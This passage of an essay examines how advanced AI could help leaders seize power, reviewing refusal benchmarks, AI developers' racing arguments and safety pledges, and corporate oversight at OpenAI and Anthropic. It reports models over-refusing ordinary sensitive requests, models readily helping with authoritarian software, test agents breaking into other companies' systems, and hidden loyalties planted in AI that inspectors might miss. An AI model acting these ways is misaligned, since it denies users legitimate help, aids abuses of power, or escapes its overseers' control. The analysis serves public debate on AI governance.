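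But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the surrounding code, all five models complied almost every time. OpenAI's model fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores. Anthropic's model raised "a significant concern" about one program but did the work anyway. Human organizations have the same weakness when each clerk handles a small part of a harmful project, but a clerk may talk to colleagues about the work afterward.

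Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgments. He also noted that tests on the public version of a model can't detect what the head of an AI company could do by changing it. The test therefore gives little information about some of the people best placed to misuse these systems.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests that named a goal but no method. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 percent of requests to take another party's power for the user. For this last kind, the refusal rate was 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would.

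Martorell and colleagues used only requests that involved no harmful or illegal means, and wanting a competitor's license can be ordinary ambition, so these figures don't measure willingness to help with coups. The models also refused 20.3 percent of sensitive requests that had nothing to do with power, so much of the difference between models may come from general caution. But refusals of these unrelated requests did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests the models were responding to the scale of the power grab itself.

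The variation between models matters more than their average refusal rate, because a leader who can choose his supplier will choose a permissive one. Some models refused about 1 percent of requests and others about 35 percent. Users who already held a dominant position were refused slightly more often overall, but the difference was not detectable within any single kind of request. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which, as Martorell and colleagues note, gives AI agents an incentive to pose as people.

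The researchers tested the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a preliminary check on eight models, they refused less often on average with it turned on. The researchers also counted only the first answer, so a persistent user might have got more help.

### Who decides what a system refuses

Soldiers who refuse an order each use their own judgment, whereas an AI system that refuses follows training its developer chose. If the system does a large share of a government's work, the developer acquires something like a veto over the government, even though voters did not elect it and cannot remove it as they can a president. Hall reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions when the company insisted on limits to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

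An AI model's refusals can also protect a ruler from his people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. These models refused to help organize people more readily than to help express opinions, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier studies found the same priorities in Chinese internet censorship. Liu and colleagues can't say whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices produced the pattern.

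Models from other countries may have a milder version of the problem. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten commercial models by requesting material that criticized governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34 percent of requests about restrictive countries, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones. People resisting a coup would need to criticize its leaders and organize quickly, so a model that refused such requests could hinder them more than it hindered the plotters.

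Training AI systems to obey the law isn't enough to stop leaders from misusing them, because rulers can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliamentary approval. After that, an AI system that refused only illegal orders would have helped him.

A system that obeys everyone isn't neutral either, since it adds to the power of whoever gives the orders. Hall thinks both sides of the dispute are partly right. He wants developers to make models better at recognizing what they are helping to build, and public institutions, regulation and contracts to determine when a model should act on what it recognizes. Someone will still need to have the power to refuse. Critch and Tsimerman likewise observe that preventing human extinction requires somebody, whether one authority or many, to have the power to do so.

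### Safeguards and their costs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers adopt and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, and that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI. If developers published the rules, legislators and courts could see what the systems would refuse. But the rules will block some legitimate work too. A government putting down an armed rebellion may give orders that look much like those of a government crushing its opponents, and people could die if a system wrongly refused in an emergency.

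They also want experts to inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties. Inspectors would need to examine both the system and how its developer trained it, and this access would give more people a chance to steal or sabotage the system. Inspectors could also find nothing wrong with an unsafe system, because a well-hidden loyalty might appear only in circumstances they had not tried.

Under the report's proposal, developers would share their strongest systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature or an independent watchdog could then use comparable AI to check the executive. But each additional user increases the risk that someone will misuse a dangerous capability. Sharing is easier to justify for systems that help people analyze budgets or detect fraud than for those that help design weapons.

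Governments could buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one company's AI would then affect only part of an army or civil service. This would cost more and make the parts harder to coordinate. It would also protect less well against a president who controlled every contract than against a disloyal supplier.

A government could also require people to approve any use of force. They would need the authority to refuse and enough time to understand what they were approving. Human approval would slow the army down, which could be a serious disadvantage against a rival without such a rule. The ruler could also fill the posts with loyalists, though even loyalists sometimes refuse, as Alpha's officers did in Moscow.

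Other measures aim to keep malevolent or fanatical people away from advanced AI. Screening candidates for the top posts would miss anyone who stole a system or took over a company later. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore favors stronger information security and controls on the large numbers of specialized chips that advanced AI requires. But security rules that keep thieves out also stop outsiders from seeing what a developer's own leaders are doing. Chip controls give the government that enforces them more power over everyone else, and a malevolent leader who later won office there would inherit that power.

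## What the leaders of AI companies have said and done

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic itself builds AI agents. People who sell something they call dangerous can't claim they didn't foresee the danger, so they need a good reason for taking the risk. That reason may not be enough, since even a surgeon with good reason to perform a risky operation usually has the patient's consent too.

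Amodei's reason is that the world is safer with his company in the race than without it.

### The argument for building it oneself

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest recent version of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with the following steps.

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The danger depends on how developers build it.
3. We are more careful than the people who would take our place.
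4. Our example makes other developers more careful too.
5. We don't speed up the field enough to cancel these gains.

If all five are true, a company lowers the total risk by taking part, even though its own product is dangerous.

A single AI company can easily argue that others will build the technology anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that staying out either deprives humanity of AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. The claim that others will build it anyway is harder to defend for the industry as a whole, because each company can cite the others as its reason to build.

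Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He argues that developers can change the odds by testing their systems, studying their inner workings and holding them back when something seems wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this for today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems. He complains that Amodei only asserts that careful work will also be enough for much more capable systems. If it isn't, even the most careful developer could cause a catastrophe.

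Amodei calls the effect of a good example a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is also some public evidence of imitation. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

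### Objections and replies

A company that joins a race may make everyone run faster. Amodei admits this, because his example has more influence if Anthropic is in the lead, and being ahead speeds up the field. Let *g* be the risk that a company removes by making the others safer, *a* the risk from its own systems, and *s* the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. Taking part lowers the total risk only if

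$$g > a + s$$

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without the company, and that the company's example removes 5 points while its own systems add 2. If the extra hurry adds 1 point, the total falls to 18 percent, but if it adds 4, the total rises to 21. Nobody has measured *g* or *s*. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole, while Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets is far too low to be worth a faster race. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

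Every company can make the same argument. If the heads of five companies each believe theirs is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and an outsider can't tell which one is right by how sincere they sound. But the argument only requires a company to be more careful than whoever would take over its customers and staff, and four of the five could meet that standard if the fifth was much worse than the rest.

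The argument also gives people a motive to deceive themselves, because it lets them do work they enjoy, become very rich and feel that they are protecting humanity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. According to Zee News, Vice President JD Vance, who opposes Amodei's policies, said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest. Their testimony is good evidence against cynicism, but it doesn't rule out self-deception, since people who deceive themselves are sincere.

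Some critics, including Vance, think that anyone who believes the warnings should stop building AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that he did not understand why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs would rush to build it. Amodei can reply that if he stopped alone, others would continue the work. Mowshowitz discusses the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei has given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do, so if he would still oppose a pause that bound everyone, competition is not his only reason for building AI.

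Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written rule about when to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

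Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

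Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. It added that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the security measures needed for later levels might be impossible without their help.

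Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has developed a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its closest competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation assumed in the argument for building. Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must then approve any decision that depends heavily on the risk from other developers.

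People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader discussing it on LessWrong found it odd to interpret a promise to delay "if needed" as a promise to delay only if others did too. Anthropic had warned that it might change the rule, but while in force, the rule did not depend on what rivals did.

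Anthropic attributes its withdrawal of the promise to competition, but it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it acted on a prediction. A company that cared nothing for safety could have kept the popular promise and defined the later safeguards so weakly that it would always comply. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than making it meaningless, though it also spares a company the embarrassment of breaking it later.

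### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Three competitors then reported similar accidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations. On August 5 Meta disclosed a break-in. On September 18 Google disclosed three that had happened four months earlier, and did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

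Four companies with different leaders had the same kind of accident within a few months. That suggests a shared cause, such as how the industry tests its models, more than one chief executive's failing. Amodei drew a similar lesson and urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Leaders have less excuse for error after a first accident, as Boeing's executives did after the first 737 MAX crash. The companies' responses to the break-ins are therefore better evidence about their leaders than the break-ins themselves. Anthropic searched its records for harm that nobody had reported, which is the opposite of willful blindness. But it announced the results nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when outsiders had also begun to look for such incidents.

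### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that determine how an AI system works) from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart,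 and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, but at most a quarter of the gap with Chinese models.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, published by Tech Trenches, gives Anthropic little credit for the delay. It argues that outsiders have only the company's word for it, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share sale. Other models had gone on sale as planned, and the share price rose by about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. The article concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise. It also argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

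Even short pauses weaken the claim that competition leaves a leader no choice. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down without being legally required to. But pauses of a few weeks don't show that either company could withstand a year-long pause.

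### Warnings from employees

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Business Today. He said both were "gambling with our lives" and racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people.

Coxon accused the companies of recklessness, and people can be reckless while caring about the victims. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Although the two men largely agreed about the danger, Coxon had left and Hubinger still held his post. They may have differed over the argument for building, which gives anyone who accepts it a reason to stay.

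Two months later the concern was more widespread. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some of the employees feared executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

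The employees know more about the unreleased models than outsiders do. They are less able to judge their executives' motives, and readers cannot tell from the number of sources how many of their colleagues agree with them.

### Whom the leaders want the public to trust

In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down but not to stop. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

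Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the call to slow down. A few days later he told a conference in San Francisco that "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing". According to MyJoyOnline, he also said people were right to be afraid and that the industry would slow down or stop if safety could not stay well ahead. He said there should be "no qualifier" on the duty to act responsibly, and criticized companies that would do so only if others did.

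Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety an engineering problem at the same event. He said that companies should not release products they lack confidence in, and that this required no new laws. Zuckerberg argued that users will abandon AI agents that don't follow their instructions and that companies face heavy liability for harm, so each company has enough reason to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking other companies to do the same.

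The case for self-regulation is strongest when the people harmed are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, like the pedestrians who breathed exhaust from leaded gasoline. Liability can protect bystanders up to a point, but it can't protect them from extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. In their statement for OpenAI, they said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* words is

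$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers its perplexity to 5. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The result depends on the text, so companies would have to test their models on the same one. A model can also acquire dangerous skills in later training that does not improve its predictions. Altman and Brockman proposed using other tests as well. They did not say where the limits should be or who would enforce them.

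| Leader | Should development slow down? | Who should set the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, without stopping | Companies at first, then also law and international agreements |
| Altman, September | Yes, and stop if safety falls behind | Companies, whatever their rivals do |
| Altman and Brockman, November | At each threshold, until developers demonstrate safeguards | Shared standards, with society deciding the ultimate limit |
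| Huang | Only when a company lacks confidence in its product | Each company, under pressure from the market |
| Zuckerberg | As much as each company's own safety work requires | Each company, with advice from outside evaluators |

Altman's two positions are compatible, because a company can act responsibly on its own and still want rules for everyone. But the November statement emphasizes rivals more, presenting shared standards as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

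Most of these positions also serve the interests of the people who hold them. A limit on every company's pace helps whoever is ahead, and Nvidia earns more when its customers build faster. Statements that agree with a speaker's interests are weak evidence about his motives, and actions that go against those interests are better evidence.

### What a costly pause shows about motive

Five things could explain these leaders' conduct: indifference, conviction, competition, error and care. Conviction here means a sincere but not fanatical belief that the company's work is good for the world.

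| Act | Explanations it fits | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge | Competition, conviction, indifference | No rival had yet forced the choice |
| AI agents break into other organizations during tests | Error, competition, indifference | Much depends on what warnings managers had received |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Care, or indifference with fear of the consequences | A damaging incident was already public |
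| Meta delays Muse | Care, or indifference with fear of the consequences | Zuckerberg called it right "for people and for us" |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Care, conviction, or indifference with fear of the consequences | Better security also protects its property |
| Altman and Brockman propose limits | Care, conviction, competition | The limits would also restrain OpenAI's rivals |

An indifferent leader may still pause if he is afraid of lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Let *C* be the cost of a pause to the company, *L* the loss the company itself can expect if it goes ahead, and *H* the expected harm to everyone else. Let *w* be the weight the leader gives to that harm, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for someone who counts strangers' losses as fully as his company's. He pauses if

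$$C < L + wH$$

Suppose a pause costs $2 billion and going ahead would cost the company $3 billion on average in lawsuits and lost customers. Even an indifferent leader, with a *w* of 0, will pause. If going ahead would instead cost the company only $1 billion and other people $50 billion, the indifferent leader would go ahead, but a *w* of just 0.05 would be enough to make him pause.

The companies had a lot to lose in the autumn of 2026. The break-ins were public, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19. Its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors. The warning was candid, and it could also help protect the company in court.

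The pauses are still some evidence that a leader cares, because a leader who cares will pause in more situations than one who only fears the consequences. As an invented example, suppose that 80 percent of caring leaders and 50 percent of indifferent ones would have paused in these circumstances. An observer who began with even odds should then put the chance that the leader cares at about 62 percent, a modest increase.

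Precautions taken when nobody was watching would be more informative about leaders' motives. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote months afterward that it had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. A company that wanted only praise would have publicized the delay sooner. But releasing a dangerous model could have led to lawsuits whether or not anyone knew about the delay, so Anthropic may also have been protecting itself.

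Internal records from before a pause could show whether executives mainly discussed the people they might hurt or the company's legal exposure. Historians have such records for NASA and General Motors. The embedded evaluators might provide something similar for AI companies, but Mowshowitz writes that the developers have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The way a company ends a pause may reveal more about its motives than its decision to begin one. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January and will decide for itself whether its safeguards are ready. If it starts before they are ready, after a rival has released a better model, competition will be the most likely explanation. If the safeguards take longer than planned and Anthropic waits, even as rivals move ahead and the press loses interest, fear for its reputation will explain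 much less of the delay.

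## Boards, whistleblowers and divided authority

If Anthropic's leaders misjudge whether their safeguards are ready, the company's directors and employees are the first people who could stop them. The fourth premise of the case against bad leaders is that checks like these do not reliably work.

Anyone meant to restrain a leader needs information the leader does not control, the power to overrule him, and nothing to gain from going ahead. At NASA in 1986, the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch did not know that engineers had objected, and the engineers could not stop it themselves. The Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf had inside knowledge and some authority, but Boeing paid their salaries.

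A check can easily lack one of the three. If a board has an independent 80 percent chance of having each, it has all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. When it later created a company to raise money from investors, the nonprofit's board kept control, with a duty to benefit humanity rather than enrich shareholders. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders did not want any one person to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a person can), "no matter how good their intents are" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

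On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered the board's work, Fortune (2023) reported.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to do this, but the practical power lay with people who could leave or withhold money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Nadella also offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back. They may also have thought the directors were wrecking their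 work without explaining why.

Two of the people whose support the board most needed changed sides. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove Altman but then signed the letter. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

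The directors could have held out. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But if nearly all the employees had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same AI there without a nonprofit board above them, so holding out would only have handed the work to another company.

The staff may also have been right to resist. Murati asked the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board might have kept more employees on its side if it had set out its evidence on the first day. Bret Taylor, who chaired the next board, said the old one had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors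 as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

### Whether the directors were right about Altman

Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They concluded that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the lawyers found no wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. The new directors owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to prefer a finding that left the deal in place. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, so outsiders cannot check the lawyers' reasoning.

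More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose to enrich themselves.

Several witnesses described Altman as dishonest. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, spoke of a "pattern of behavior" involving his candor and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony can be consistent with WilmerHale's finding about product safety, because a director can stop trusting what an executive says about safety reviews without deciding that any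 product is dangerous.

Altman denied the charge under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury took about two hours to decide Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

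Some of the witnesses had reasons to be hostile to Altman. Toner had lost her board seat, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Murati's account is still among the more credible, because she had wanted Altman to stay in charge.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long profile of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke with more than 100 people close to him. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found an accumulation of incidents rather than a single decisive act. Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them. The reporters found no evidence for damaging claims that Altman's rivals were spreading about his private life. Altman told them he had a habit of trying to please people and had changed over time. Farrow thought he was more sincere than his harshest critics allow.

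One episode in the profile suggests that employees can restrain executives as well as protect them. According to Farrow, OpenAI's leaders once considered selling advanced AI to competing governments, including China's and Russia's, and some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI replied that the plan was one of many ideas and went nowhere. Farrow did not say whether the threats were the reason it was dropped.

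These events do not settle whether Altman was at fault, and nobody has claimed that a catastrophe was imminent that week. The fourth premise does not depend on either point. The directors removed their chief executive because they had decided they could not trust him, but they could not make the removal last. They also had trouble getting information he did not control. Tasha McCauley, a director who also voted to remove him, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. They learned much of what they knew from Sutskever and other senior staff who came to them.

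OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company after a 2025 reorganization. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If blocking a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose almost $17 billion that it could have given to charity. Its directors would therefore have a respectable reason, as well as a selfish one, to allow the release.

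### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against its stockholders' profits. But only stockholders in such a company can elect, remove or sue directors, so the directors are not answerable to the public. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave a special class of shares to a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

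These shares let the trustees choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions and can ask for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to design the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can withhold the requested information to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

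| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | Sitting directors | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
| Power over the chief executive | Could dismiss him | Can replace directors, who can dismiss him |
| Main source of information | Executives | Executives, with a right to ask for more |
| Who could undo its decisions | Staff and investors, by leaving | Staff and investors, by leaving, or stockholders, by changing the Trust |

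The most contested provision lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows as the trustees gain power. Morley and colleagues call this provision a failsafe, and Anthropic defends it on the grounds that nobody gets such an experiment right the first time. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees. The company and some long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms, but members of the public cannot.

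Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 made its founders more important to the Trust's survival. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, while the Trust can appoint a majority of directors. If those votes carry the same weight on stockholder proposals to change the Trust, impatient investors could not form the supermajority needed to abolish it without the founders. But the trustees would then depend on the founders for protection, including the chief executive, whom they may one day need to overrule.

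So far Anthropic's trustees have mainly used their power to appoint directors, including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. They have not publicly removed a director or reversed a major decision. That could mean executives anticipate the trustees' objections, or that the trustees raise few. The trustees also have a say under Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, but the company wrote that policy and can revise it.

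If the directors appointed by the trustees ever dismissed Amodei, employees who trusted him could follow him to another company, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. The directors would have a better chance if they had a successor ready, had secured the company's supply of computing power, and could immediately tell the staff what he had done.

### What employees can see, and what it costs them to tell

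Employees see things that directors and regulators usually don't, such as failed tests missing from the final report or a safety review shortened to meet a deadline. Outsiders see the finished model and the company's description of it.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had for years required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature does not prove that he read the clause, but it makes ignorance a weaker excuse. OpenAI dropped the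 terms and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises and said it would not enforce them.

These agreements were dangerous even if OpenAI never enforced them, because former employees had to decide whether to speak without knowing that it wouldn't. Those who stayed quiet also left no record of their concerns, so directors could have mistaken their silence for satisfaction.

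California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to state or federal authorities or to a manager. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the report's status, and share reports with directors every quarter, though an officer accused in a report does not receive it.

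SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a danger would have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to the press, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements.

Evidence from other industries suggests that employees often expose wrongdoing and suffer considerably for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

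That figure probably overstates the danger to a typical whistleblower, because it comes from famous frauds at companies with a great deal to hide. A 2010 survey of US federal employees gives a lower estimate. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. People also tend to report smaller problems internally first, and those reports seem to help. Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies whose employees made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Those companies may also have had better managers, so the reporting system may not explain the whole difference.

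Rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of what the government recovers from a fraudulent company, Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. An employee with millions of dollars in an AI company's shares may lose far more by damaging the company than by losing the job, and the law can't protect the value of those shares.

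### Two keys for the crew, one for the president

A whistleblower supplies information but usually can't stop what they report. Requiring two people to agree lets either of them stop an action, and the best-known example is the control of nuclear weapons. Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone. To launch land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control center must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew elsewhere must also send the launch command.

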